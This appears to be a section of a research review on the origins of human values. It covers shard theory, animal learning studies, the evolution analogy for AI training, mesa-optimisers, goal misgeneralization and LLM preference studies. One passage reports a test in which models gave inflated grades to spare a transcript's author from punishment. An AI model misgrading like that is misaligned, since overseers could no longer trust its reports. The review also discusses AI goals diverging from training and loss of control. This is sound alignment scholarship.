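A shard theorist can reply that two children in one home don't get the same rewards. Parents may treat them differently, they have different friends, and the same hug may please one child more than the other. The study also compared families within one country, so it couldn't detect values that the whole culture teaches. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the theory hard to test, since nobody has measured the thousands of small rewards that supposedly made the difference. The result still counts against any simple theory that parents train values into their children.

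Of the three questions that divide the two accounts, this research bears mostly on how much of the content of values is fixed by genes. It shows that genes affect how strongly a person holds particular values compared with other people, but it can't show whether they do so through many detailed drives or through a few rewards that vary in strength.

Miller expects AI systems to use people's genomes to predict their values. But if common genetic variants explain at most 9.3% of the variance in a personality score, even the best possible prediction from those variants would have a correlation of only about 0.3 with the score (the square root of 0.093). Asking the person a few questions would work much better.

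### Monkeys, snakes and flowers

Experiments can reveal more about the mechanism than twin studies can, because an experimenter controls what an animal has a chance to learn. Rhesus monkeys born in the wild usually fear snakes, but those raised in laboratories usually don't. In 1984 Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and colleagues let six young laboratory monkeys watch their wild-born parents react in terror to snakes. Five of the six became intensely afraid of snakes, although no snake had ever hurt them, and they were still afraid three months later.

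Cook and Mineka (1989) then tested whether monkeys would learn to fear anything they saw another monkey fear. They edited videotapes so that the same frightened monkey appeared to be reacting to a toy snake in one version and to artificial flowers in the other. Laboratory monkeys who watched the snake version became afraid of toy snakes, but those who watched the flower version didn't become afraid of flowers. In a second experiment, monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

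In a 1990 follow-up, each monkey saw films of both objects. Some saw a monkey that was terrified of the snake and calm around the flowers, and they learned to fear snakes. Others saw the reverse and learned to fear neither. When Cook and Mineka used the same images to signal where food was, the monkeys learned about flowers as readily as about snakes. The difference appeared only when they were learning fear, which suggests that flowers aren't just harder for monkeys to notice or remember.

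The monkeys learned this fear, as shard theory would expect, and their genes had limited in advance what they could easily learn to fear. A simple rule that strengthens the link between an unpleasant experience and whatever the monkey has in mind would treat snakes and flowers alike. To fit the results, the rule needs an addition, such as different learning rates for different objects. If, for illustration, the rate were 0.5 for snakes and 0.05 for flowers, then after three films the fear of snakes would have reached 0.875 of its full strength and the fear of flowers about 0.14.

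Genes could produce this difference without containing any concept of a snake, through a crude detector like the one Byrnes proposes for spiders. Pope and Turner could accept such a detector as more inborn circuitry, but they would then have to admit that the circuitry is less crude than their summaries suggest, especially if people have similar biases about food, mates, infants and rivals.

The monkey experiments therefore support an answer between the two accounts on how much of the content of values genes fix. As in kin detection, genes seem to specify a type of cue, and experience determines whether the feeling develops and what it is directed towards. The experiments are also somewhat relevant to the form of values. The young monkeys in the 1984 study were also afraid of snakes in a different setting from the one where they had watched their parents, so a fear learned in one place can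 also occur in another.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge (2013) taught rats to associate a metal lever with salt water. Whenever the lever slid into the cage, the rat received a squirt of water in its mouth, about three times as salty as the sea. The lever was only a signal, so pressing it made no difference. The rats soon learned to turn away from it, and some retreated to the far side of the cage. They eagerly approached a different lever that signaled sugar water.

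Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with drugs that drained their bodies of sodium and created a strong appetite for salt. The rats had never lacked salt before, and every experience they'd had with the salt lever had been disgusting. Yet when the lever next appeared, they ran to it, sniffed it and gnawed at it from the start. No salt came with the lever during this test, so they couldn't have discovered that the taste had become pleasant.

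The usual rule for updating reward estimates can't explain this. If the salt water has a reward of −1, the learning rate is 0.5 and the rat's estimate for the lever starts at 0, the estimate after three squirts is −0.875. Lack of sodium would make the next squirt rewarding, but the estimate changes only after that squirt arrives. When the deprived rat first sees the lever, the estimate is still −0.875, so the rule predicts that the rat will turn away. It doesn't help to assume that deprivation strengthens the rat's response to everything it has learned, because doubling −0.875 gives −1.75, which predicts stronger avoidance.

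We can explain the reversal if the rat learned what the lever predicts, and some other circuit decides how good that is. After three squirts, the rat's expectation of a salty taste is 0.875. An inborn circuit that monitors the body's sodium, probably with the help of the hypothalamus, multiplies this expectation by the current worth of salt:

ordinary state: 0.875 × (−1) = −0.875

lacking sodium: 0.875 × 1 = 0.875

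The lever becomes attractive as soon as the body's state changes, and the rat doesn't need to learn anything new.

This is a serious problem for any theory that treats values as just habits strengthened by reward. The baby's juice shard grew from earlier rewards for juice, but the rats had no such history with intense salt. Shard theorists count a lack of sodium as part of the context, so they could say that it activated a different shard. But that shard would also have to grow from past rewards, and the rats had never been rewarded for getting salt when they needed it. A shard might have grown from the mild saltiness they had presumably enjoyed in their ordinary food, but it is unclear why it would stay inactive whenever the rats were healthy and then override everything they had learned about the lever when they lacked sodium.

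Shard theory can survive if it is amended so that inborn drives respond directly to the brain's predictions, as they do in Byrnes's theory, instead of only rewarding the animal afterwards. (Byrnes discussed salt-deprived rats in 2020, before shard theory existed.) But the amendment would give genes more continuing influence over an adult's choices than they have in Pope and Turner's description of how shards bid for plans.

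How far this extends to people's other values is uncertain. Sodium is essential to life and has its own taste receptors, so a special appetite for it was both useful and feasible to evolve. There may be no comparable circuit that revalues a friendship or a principle. People do experience milder versions of the effect. For example, the thought of a rich meal can be tempting before a large dinner and sickening by the end of it.

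The experiment suggests that the brain works out at least some values afresh from a prediction and a present need, rather than storing them as fixed strengths. This also matters for inferring values from behaviour. An observer who had watched these rats for weeks would have concluded that they hated the salt lever, but this would have stopped being true as soon as their bodies ran short of sodium.

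### If this situation, then this behaviour

The best known evidence that people's behaviour depends on the setting comes from the psychologists Walter Mischel and Yuichi Shoda. In 1994, they and Jack Wright published a study of children at a residential summer camp, many of whom had behavioural problems. Observers watched each child for more than 150 hours over six weeks and recorded how the child responded in five kinds of situation: when another child teased or provoked them, when another child was friendly, and when an adult praised, warned or punished them.

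The researchers wanted to know whether a child who is aggressive in one situation and mild in another is just inconsistent. An example with invented numbers shows why they couldn't answer this with an average.

| Aggressive responses per ten occasions | Child A | Child B |
|---|---|---|
| Teased by another child | 8 | 2 |
| Warned by an adult | 2 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 5 |

The two children would get the same score on a questionnaire about aggression in general, although anyone who knew them could tell them apart. If Child A shows the same pattern next month, the pattern is a feature of that child and not an accident. Mischel and Shoda found many such patterns. When they split their observations of a child into two sets, the two profiles tended to be similar, though much more so for some children and some kinds of behaviour than for others. In 1995 they proposed that each person has a stable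 network of thoughts, feelings and goals, and that different situations activate different parts of it.

This sounds much like shard theory, and it is good evidence that stable dispositions can depend on context. But Mischel and Shoda didn't trace how the children acquired these patterns, so the findings aren't evidence that reward produced them. A child could, for example, be born more sensitive to threats from adults than to threats from other children.

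Researchers who study values start from nearly the opposite assumption. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025) defines values as broad goals that apply across situations, and Twito and Knafo-Noam describe them as typically stable over time and across situations. Taciano Milfont and colleagues (2016) found evidence that values are stable over time when they surveyed nearly 4,000 New Zealanders twice, three years apart. People who cared more than others about a value in the first survey mostly still did in the second. Moral attitudes may be less stable. The study that Haidt criticised found that people's moral concerns changed substantially over time, although poor measurement could produce the same result.

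Values that depend on context could still produce stable answers to a questionnaire. Someone who fills in the same form at home three years later is in much the same context as before. The forms also ask about people in general terms, so Child A could truthfully report the same average every year. To test shard theory, researchers would need to measure someone's values repeatedly in several different settings, then check whether the person's general answers or their record in similar settings better predicted what they did in a new one.

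Until someone does this, the evidence on the form of adult values supports both a broad ordering of what matters to a person and a detailed pattern of exceptions to it. A specification that included only the ordering would describe Child A and Child B identically.

### Deliberate control

People can also deliberately act against their habits. A dieter may turn down juice in a kitchen where she has often drunk it, because of something she read elsewhere and was never rewarded for. Critics therefore object that shard theory describes conditioning, the kind of learning by which a rat connects a lever with food, and neglects the deliberate thought that lets people apply one goal everywhere. If they are right, adult values should be less tied to particular settings than the theory implies.

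Brain research supports the view that both current goals and past rewards influence attention. In 2002 Maurizio Corbetta and Gordon Shulman distinguished a brain network that directs attention according to a person's current goals from another that interrupts when something important happens, such as a smell of smoke during a lecture. Brian Anderson and colleagues reported in 2016 that colours that had earlier earned people money kept capturing their attention, especially in people whose brains released more dopamine, a chemical involved in reward.

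Deliberate goals may even change how much a person wants something. In 2009 Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel scanned the brains of 37 dieters while they chose between foods. They looked at an area behind the forehead whose activity rises with how much a person wants an option. In dieters with good self-control, this activity reflected both how tasty and how healthy a food was, while in the others it reflected only taste. The successful dieters' concern for health therefore seems to have changed how much they wanted unhealthy food, rather than just overruling a desire that was as strong as ever.

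This doesn't refute shard theory, which allows shards to influence plans. Pope and Turner attribute the shopper's deliberate choice to stay out of the sweets aisle to her health shards. Control is also far from complete, since people do break diets. But if a health shard can be active in any kitchen, restaurant or supermarket, we learn very little about health from the claim that values are strongest in situations like those where people learned them. The theory is informative about a value only when it predicts where that value will be weak.

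Language probably makes the biggest difference. A person can put a principle she learned from the treatment of dogs into words and apply it to pigs she has never met, which a rat can't do. This kind of moral reasoning, which Pope and Turner admit they can't yet explain, takes values furthest from their origins. Shard theory's account of the form of mature values therefore looks more accurate for likings, fears and habits than for principles people have put into words. Most people would mention those principles first if asked about their values.

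### Was any of this new?

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, accepts most of shard theory's claims, but wrote in a review of Pope and Turner's main essay that almost none of the true claims were original. Most had appeared earlier, mainly in work on predictive processing and in models of the mind as a collection of parts. He found the new claims mostly confused, including the idea that genes can't access human values. He also complained that the new vocabulary made it harder for readers to find the older research and for researchers in other fields to contribute.

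He is largely right about the history. Mischel and Shoda had described stable reactions that depend on the situation almost thirty years before, and evolutionary psychologists had long written about conflicts between specialised motives. Shard theorists acknowledge that their picture of the brain owes a lot to Byrnes. They mainly added a way of combining these ideas, along with proposals about how shards bargain, protect themselves and respond to reflection. Those proposals have less evidence behind them than the rest of the theory.

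Shard theory can be true without being original, and its lack of originality helps in one way, because decades of older experiments count as tests of it. But shard theorists could have used those experiments sooner. When Pope and Turner described reward as something that strengthens whatever came just before it, Robinson and Berridge's results had been out for nine years, and Cook and Mineka had shown more than thirty years earlier that fear attaches to some things more easily than others.

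Kulveit's charge matters most for deciding what to look for when specifying human values. If shards are roughly what psychologists have been studying under other names, an investigator can start with existing methods. They could record what people do across many situations, as the observers at the summer camp did, and change a person's needs or attention to see which of their choices change.

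## Whether evolution's case predicts what AI training produces, 2019–2026

AI safety researchers have a practical interest in where human values come from. Companies train modern AI systems by repeatedly adjusting them to score higher on some measure. Nobody writes the systems' goals in by hand, so developers can't look up whether those goals match what training rewarded. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that human evolution was the only known case to learn from. He said that natural selection had optimised our ancestors for inclusive fitness, a simple and exact target, yet people don't pursue it.

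### An optimiser that produces another optimiser

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) set out the argument in general terms. They define an optimiser strictly as a system that searches through possibilities for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching.

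Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a neural network. The network it finds usually isn't an optimiser itself; one that labels photographs, for example, generally just labels them. But if planning helps with a task, training might produce a network that compares possible plans and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser (from a Greek word for "below") and the training process the base optimiser.

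Networks that perform equally well in training may have different goals, because training selects them for how well they perform, not for why. Suppose a network learns to get through mazes and earns a point for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. A network that aims for doors and one that aims for red things will earn the same points. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the network that aims for red things may search just as skilfully but go to a red object instead of a door.

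Hubinger and colleagues use humans as their example from nature, with natural selection as the base optimiser that produced brains that plan. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out fixed responses that worked in the past, but people can do things that selection never tested, such as building computers. They pursue their own goals and may do badly by evolution's standard, for instance by deciding not to have children.

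In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with human evolution only an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, proof that an optimiser can produce another optimiser with a different goal. They don't expect the comparison to survive close scrutiny. The human case therefore shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens or how different the goals are likely to be.

### Two ways to draw the comparison

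To predict the results of AI training from the human case, we have to decide which part of that case corresponds to training. Hubinger and colleagues compare training to evolution. Byrnes, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, compares it to a person's learning over a lifetime. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could handle roughly the range of problems people can.) In his comparison, the engineers correspond to evolution, and the program they write corresponds to the genome.

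| | Evolution as training | Evolution as designer |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection corresponds to | The training process | The engineers |
| A person's learning corresponds to | What the system does after training | The training process |
| The target is | Inclusive fitness | Innate reward |
| The result is | People who rarely care about fitness itself | People who care about many things that brought them reward |

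Byrnes prefers his comparison because he expects people to design the learning method for AGI and choose its rewards. He reasons that automatic search is good at producing programs that need little computing power but are too complicated for people to write, such as a program that recognises trucks. Learning methods, by contrast, can take weeks to run on powerful computers, but they rest on a few general principles, and people have designed all the well-known ones.

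The conclusion depends heavily on whether AI training is compared to evolution or to a human lifetime. If training corresponds to evolution, it missed its target almost completely in the human case, and an AI might end up with goals that have little to do with what its developers rewarded. The miss is much smaller if training corresponds to a lifetime. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope (2022) points out that someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and he doubts that such a person would wipe them out if given enormous power.

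Pope doesn't claim that people are aligned with their rewards, since most would refuse direct stimulation of their reward circuits. By his analogy, an AI might come to care about the things it was dealing with when it earned reward, rather than about reward itself.

This helps developers only if they can choose the right rewards. If evolution is the designer, sweetness is a reward that led people to nourishing food, but people went on to invent sweeteners with almost no nourishment in them. Similarly, a developer who rewards an AI for answers that users like might get an AI that cares about being liked. Byrnes says he has no idea which of the two routes would make it easier to build safe AI, and he expects serious problems with both.

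Pope argues that human learning is better evidence than evolution because our species evolved only once, under conditions researchers are unsure about, whereas there are billions of people, and researchers can watch them learn and run experiments. He estimated that human learning should supply roughly 60% of our evidence about how goals relate to training, and evolution roughly 4%. He later shifted much of the weight to results from AI itself.

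### What selection could reach

Pope's central argument is that selection shaped human values only indirectly, by acting on the reward circuits and the way the brain learns, which then produced values in each person's surroundings. If we knew all about someone's reward circuits, learning and experience, we could learn nothing more about their values from evolutionary history, just as we could learn nothing more about a cake from the baker's intentions once we knew the ingredients and the oven. In practice nobody knows the reward circuits that well, so evolutionary history still helps us guess what they are.

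Pope and Hubinger et al. both point out that selection faced an obstacle AI training needn't face: our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness. An AI that learns from human writing encounters the idea of honesty very often, so training can attach a goal to it, though this isn't guaranteed. One reader asked Pope how an AI would learn to value the correct version of an idea that philosophers still argue about, such as doing what is right.

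*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) addresses a related prediction, the "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods that kept its goals acceptable stop working. People who expect this often cite human history, in which abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards.

Pope explains that growth by what happens to learning at death. In most species, everything an animal has learned dies with it, and only its genes are passed on. If a human brain adjusts itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a 20-year generation:

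2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion

Selection makes one adjustment per generation, while a brain makes many. Once people could teach each other, some of what they learned outlived them. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 did, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. The estimate is very rough, because Pope treats one adjustment in a brain as worth at least as much as one generation of selection, but it shows how abilities could rise quickly without much change in the brain.

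Unlike evolution, AI developers don't let a system learn for a billion steps, then delete it and keep only a small improvement in the method of learning. They can also step in during training, whereas selection can't correct a young man who is learning to prefer celibacy. Pope concludes that the human leap in capability had causes that AI development lacks.

A reader of *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* later asked whether its argument still holds for AI models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Such a model does a lot of work between training updates, somewhat as a brain does between generations. Another reader replied that training can still adjust the model in response to its reasoning, and that the model doesn't start from nothing after each problem.

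### Are modern people a new training run?

Many people cite contraception as a case of a mind that learned in one environment and misbehaved in another. Pope objects that people living today learned their values in modern surroundings, rather than learning them in the ancestral environment and then moving to a modern one. In his view, ancestral and modern humans are two separate training runs with different data, so their differences don't show what happens when a trained system is placed in a new environment.

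He is right about learned values, but innate drives are different. The liking for sugar evolved in the ancestral environment and works much the same way in supermarkets today. If inborn circuits also keep responding directly to what a person expects, as the experiment with salt-deprived rats suggests, then part of each adult's motivation did evolve in one environment and now operates in another.

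In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz found Pope's argument about separate runs worrying even if true, because it would mean that a system's values depend heavily on the details of its training, which developers keep changing as they build more capable systems.

### How much the human case should change our minds

Mowshowitz imagines a history in which civilisation developed gradually over millions of years and people consciously tried to spread their genes. Anyone who saw that would worry less about AI. His main objection is that, by the general logic of evidence, our actual history must then be at least somewhat worrying.

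This is correct, but the worry may be very small. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 50% chance that optimisers generally produce minds with goals far from the target, and that if they do, there is a 95% chance that people would not pursue fitness. The size of the worry then depends on how likely people were to ignore fitness even if optimisers usually hit their targets.

| Chance that people would ignore fitness anyway | Belief in a general tendency, given people as they are | Belief if people had pursued fitness |
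|---|---|---|
| 60% | 61% | 11% |
| 90% | 51% | 33% |

In the lower row, a world where people sought fitness would have been very reassuring, but the actual world raises the estimate by only one percentage point. Pope took a similar position in his answer to Mowshowitz. He thought causes specific to evolution made the actual outcome almost certain and the imagined one close to impossible.

For values, the lower row seems closer to the truth, because obstacles specific to evolution, such as the long delay before reproductive success, made people likely to ignore fitness regardless of what happens in AI training. The human case is therefore weak evidence that training usually misses its target, though it is still a good example of how that can happen.

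Mowshowitz also disputes how special the human case is. Pope thinks AI abilities could still grow quickly if AIs did AI research or sought out their own training data, but he expects the change to be less abrupt. Mowshowitz says these processes closely resemble people teaching their children. He adds that selection restrains culture, but only slowly. It kept celibate religious communities small, but many cultures now change faster than it can act on them.

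### Did evolution succeed?

Jacob Cannell, another writer on AI, rejects the premise that evolution failed. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measures success by the number of copies of human genes and says humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. If having goals that differ from fitness were disastrous for fitness, he would expect to find ruins left by other intelligent species whose intelligence had led them to stop reproducing.

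A commenter objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, rather than large numbers, and that this can be bad for the species. Suppose creatures reproduce without mating, and f is the share that carry a certain gene. A carrier leaves 1.2 − 0.3f offspring on average, and a non-carrier leaves 1.1 − 0.3f. Carriers always average 0.1 more offspring, so the gene spreads until every creature has it. The population grew by 10% a generation before the gene appeared, but it shrinks by 10% a generation once all carry it, even though selection has worked as usual.

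Cannell replied that selection also acts between groups and species, and that his argument needs only a measure on which humans haven't failed. The commenter answered that this amounts to picking an extreme outcome of a search and then declaring that it had been the target. The usual measure is how many copies of their genes people leave, and many people knowingly leave fewer than they could. Another participant noted that people with the most freedom to choose tend to have fewer children.

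The objection is right about what selection favours. The absence of ruins is also weak evidence, because as far as we know only one lineage has ever built cities, so few species had the chance to fail in this way. But Cannell has shown that an agent can serve a target well without wanting it. Proxies for fitness led people to farm, trade and practise medicine, and the population grew enormously. That growth may encourage someone who cares only about results, but it is weak evidence of what people value.

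### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Soares brought the evolutionary argument to a wide audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that if people build superhuman AI, they will lose control of it by default. They use evolution to support one step of this argument, the claim that developers won't get the goals they train for. Selection gave people a taste for sugary food, and people then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. An observer who knew only that selection favoured well-fed ancestors could hardly have predicted sucralose. Yudkowsky and Soares think the link between an AI's training and what it ends up caring about would be just as complicated, and perhaps impossible to predict even in principle.

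Sucralose is a better example for them than contraception, because it doesn't depend on whether people could have valued fitness. It shows that even a simple inborn reward can lead to unexpected behaviour when people gain new abilities. That difficulty remains even if evolution corresponds to the AI's designer.

The philosopher William MacAskill gave perhaps the strongest reply in a review of the book. He argued that evolution had no aim of producing creatures that would still pursue fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, while AI developers will be trying to do something like that. Developers can test a system in many situations, including ones chosen to make it fail. They can also shape its behaviour much more finely than selection shaped minds through genes, and partly examine its internal workings. MacAskill accepts evolution as an illustration of how a trained system may surprise its makers,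 but not as evidence of how hard alignment is.

These advantages help only as far as the tests resemble what the system will face later. A developer who had tested human ancestors with fruit and honey would have learned little about how later humans would respond to sucralose. Some of the book's defenders add that Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to illustrate a possibility, not to infer AI goals directly from human ones.

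Other reviewers questioned the surrounding argument. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, found many of the book's examples confusing and some of its premises underexplained. Transformer's *Book Review* complained that the book doesn't convincingly explain why humans keep monkeys around if powerful minds remove whatever obstructs their aims. The fragment view suggests that humans do so because many people have some sympathy for animals. But sympathy evolved under particular conditions, and an AI might not acquire it.

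By 2026 the critics had begun to argue that the comparison was out of date. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that we can now learn more from experiments on AI systems than from evolution, even if the experiments aren't very good. It compares the evolution argument to the fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people. That is useful to know before a war starts, but nobody would use it to estimate the casualties of a current war when direct reports exist.

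The essay also disputes how far people have departed from evolution's target, arguing that selection favours heritable traits rather than copies of a molecule. If selection favoured copies of DNA, organisms could easily pack extra copies into every cell, but they generally don't. Most people want there to be future people much like themselves, so they want something close to what selection favours. One commenter replied that humans have babies at a rate far above chance but far below the maximum, and that whether to call this aligned is a matter of interpretation.

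Critics and defenders agree on some points. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that a process that selects for one thing can produce a mind that wants another. Another commenter pointed out that the underlying argument doesn't need evolution. If we know only that a complicated system did well in training, we don't know how it did so, and therefore can't be sure what it will do elsewhere. Critics and defenders still disagree about how often training goes wrong and how badly, and they would need evidence from AI systems to settle that.

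### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a real version of the red doors. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained small neural networks to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network saw the whole maze from above and earned a reward when the mouse reached the cheese. In one version, the cheese was always somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right, so going to the corner was nearly the same as going to the cheese.

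Turner and co-authors studied this version in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the empty corner. In mazes where the two routes split, the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese if the cheese was close to the split. Straight-line distance seemed to matter as well as path length, even though the mouse can't walk through walls.

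Turner and his co-authors then looked inside the network. Partway through its calculations, the network produces channels, which are grids of numbers that roughly correspond to a map of the maze. They found 11 channels that tracked the cheese's position. When they raised a number in one of these channels, the mouse was often drawn towards the matching place in the maze, even though there was no cheese there. They also recorded how the network's internal numbers changed when cheese was present, and subtracting that change made the mouse largely ignore real cheese. Their control was only partial, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing the channels.

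The experiment confirms that training on one target can produce a system that also pursues another. It also fits shard theory, in which several learned influences compete and the situation helps decide which prevails. But the behaviour doesn't rule out a single utility function that assigns value to both cheese and the corner and accounts for distance. The edits also didn't show that the network compares possible routes, so it may not be an optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense.

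We can learn very little about people from the mouse experiment. The network had one kind of reward and one kind of task, and it stopped learning when training ended, whereas people have many innate drives and never stop learning. At most, the experiment shows that reward learning can produce competing influences that depend on context. Psychologists and neuroscientists would have to find out whether it does so in human brains.

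### Do larger language models have more coherent preferences?

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for something closer to a utility function. They gave language models, which learn mainly by predicting human writing, many pairs of outcomes and asked which one they preferred. The outcomes ranged from sums of money to events affecting the whole world. For each model, they fitted a formula in which every outcome x has an average utility μ and a spread σ:

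P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ turns the result into a probability. If one outcome's average utility is 1 higher than the other's and both spreads are 1, the model should choose that outcome about 76% of the time.

This formula fits a model poorly if the model's preferences are incoherent. For example, no set of utilities can represent a preference for a holiday over a car, a car over a computer, and a computer over a holiday. Mazeika and colleagues found that the formula fitted more capable models better, and that the largest models rarely had such circular preferences. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was also closer to the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results, as it would be for an agent that maximises expected utility.

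This finding is stronger because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance, so the model's choices could have failed to fit. They also reported that the utilities stayed much the same when they translated and reworded the questions and placed unrelated text before them.

Later work found less stability. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in how they presented a question about cultural values could substantially change a language model's answer. They also re-examined Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o seemed to value lives in some countries more than in others. The original questions had forced the model to choose. When Khan and her co-authors let it answer that it had no preference, it mostly did.

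These results only partly conflict. Someone who must choose between two equally good apples may take the left one every time, and a formula fitted to her choices will show a preference that she would deny having. A model's forced choices can likewise be coherent without showing a real preference. Whether a model's preferences persist when the context changes seems to depend on the change, and rewording a question is a milder change than offering a new kind of answer.

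The newsletter Changing Lanes, in a repost of its *Book Review*, criticised Yudkowsky and Soares for never establishing that a capable AI must come to want things. It later added a report from the AI company Anthropic as a possible sign that AIs were beginning to want things. In one test, models graded transcripts and gave good grades about 74% of the time when they had learned that a bad grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. They gave good grades 3% of the time when a good grade would lead to punishment.

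A reluctance to cause punishment explains both results, though someone who saw only the grades would think the models had no stable standard. To find a steady preference, an investigator may have to vary the context and see what stays the same.

Even a preference that passed every such test would reveal little about where human values come from. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text by people who already have values, and a model may have picked up its reluctance from the many passages about mercy and unfair punishment. A child develops such feelings with a body, innate drives and far less text, and we can't learn how by measuring a model's preferences.

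## Reverse-engineering innate social drives, 2022–2026

A young child may cry because a friend is crying. If an innate reward causes this, researchers could try to work out that reward and others like it without first describing the many values people build on them. Steven Byrnes has argued for this approach since 2022. He thinks people probably have dozens of innate drives, and he is most interested in the ones behind compassion, spite and the desire for approval.

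These drives are hard to explain because the steering subsystem, where Byrnes locates innate drives, doesn't understand social situations. An earlier version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* gives the example of hearing from Jun that Xiu thinks you're cute. Hearing that Fang thinks so would feel very different, but the two messages are much the same kind of data, and genes can't specify which neurons will represent Xiu.

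Byrnes rejected one of his earlier explanations as wrong before publishing his current hypothesis in 2024. He developed the hypothesis in two November 2025 essays, *Social drives 1* and *Social drives 2*, and revised the 2024 version as a preprint in May 2026.

### From a face to a feeling

Suppose Anna comes round a corner and sees her friend Tom slumped on a bench. According to Byrnes, the following happens in quick succession:

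1. Crude inborn detectors in her brainstem respond to signs of a human being, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking.
2. The detectors set off a "social attention reflex", which turns her eyes and thoughts to Tom. (Before the revision, Byrnes described this as a signal that one is thinking of a member of one's own species.) A learned predictor can also set it off when she only thinks of Tom.
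3. The reflex takes her attention off her own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. Her idea of misery usually follows what her own body feels, but now it responds to whatever else is on her mind, which is Tom. She has learned that slumped shoulders go with misery, so the idea becomes active.
4. Another predictor has learned from Anna's own bad moments that the idea of misery goes with displeasure, so it signals displeasure. Because the reflex is active, the steering subsystem treats the displeasure as Tom's.

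For this to work, the predictor in the last step has to stop learning while Anna attends to Tom. Suppose it links misery to displeasure with a strength of 1, and Anna is content. If it kept learning, each thought of a miserable friend would count as a false alarm. At a learning rate of 0.5, the strength would fall to 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and she would soon hardly register other people's misery. Byrnes therefore proposes that this predictor learns only while she is paying attention to her own body.

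The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy didn't have to evolve as a special ability, because it follows naturally from how brains learn about reward. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains can easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. The falling strengths illustrate his point, since ordinary learning would teach Anna to separate Tom's misery from her own. But nobody has observed the pause in learning that is supposed to prevent this.

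The result is much simpler than what people usually mean by empathy. Anna only has to associate Tom with misery, without imagining being him. It also covers only feelings. She may work out that Tom is looking at a saxophone, but the steering subsystem can't use that information because it has signals for things like pain and goosebumps and none for saxophones. Byrnes infers that people have no direct innate reactions to what others see or think.

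A reader of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* suggested that genes might instead connect particular facial expressions directly to a reaction. Byrnes doubts this is the main explanation, because blind people seem to have normal social intuitions. He feels "pretty good" about the steps involving attention and reading feelings, but is less sure of them than of the innate detectors and learned predictors.

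### Compassion, spite and the wish to be liked

Registering Tom's misery doesn't yet give Anna a reason to help him. Byrnes adds two more signals, one for whether the other person is a friend or an enemy and one for how much seems to be at stake in dealing with them. He identifies the stakes with a brief jump in bodily arousal when she recognises the person. He draws all this as a diagram, but its simplest version amounts to

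reward = f × s × p

Here f runs from −1 (an enemy) to 1 (a friend), s is the stakes, from 0 to 1, and p is how pleased the other person seems, from −1 to 1. The table applies the formula to invented cases.

| What Anna notices | f | s | p | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her neighbour is pleased | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Her boss is pleased | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Her rival is pleased | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.36 |
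| Her rival is upset | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.36 |

Anna likes her neighbour and her boss equally, but her boss's moods affect her three times as much. She finds her rival's distress as rewarding as her boss's pleasure. The formula leaves out some details, such as Byrnes's suggestion that very high arousal is unpleasant in itself.

He is vague about what makes someone a friend. People may start to register as friends when good things happen around them, for instance because they give us food when we are hungry. This fits a psychological study described by USC Dornsife, in which participants came to care more about a person after learning to associate that person's joy with a reward for themselves, and kept caring when the rewards stopped. But shard theorists would expect much the same from reward learning alone, without any innate signal for friends.

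Byrnes derives the wish to be liked from the same circuit. The circuit responds especially strongly when someone looks Anna in the eye or says "hey" to get her attention, and that person is almost always thinking about her then. The rewards therefore tend to come when people are pleased *with her*, and she learns to want that.

In the 2025 essays, he divides the circuit's rewards into four groups.

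| | The other person isn't thinking about Anna | The other person is thinking about Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy: she wants them to be happy | Approval: she wants them to think well of her |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude: she wants them to suffer | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight |

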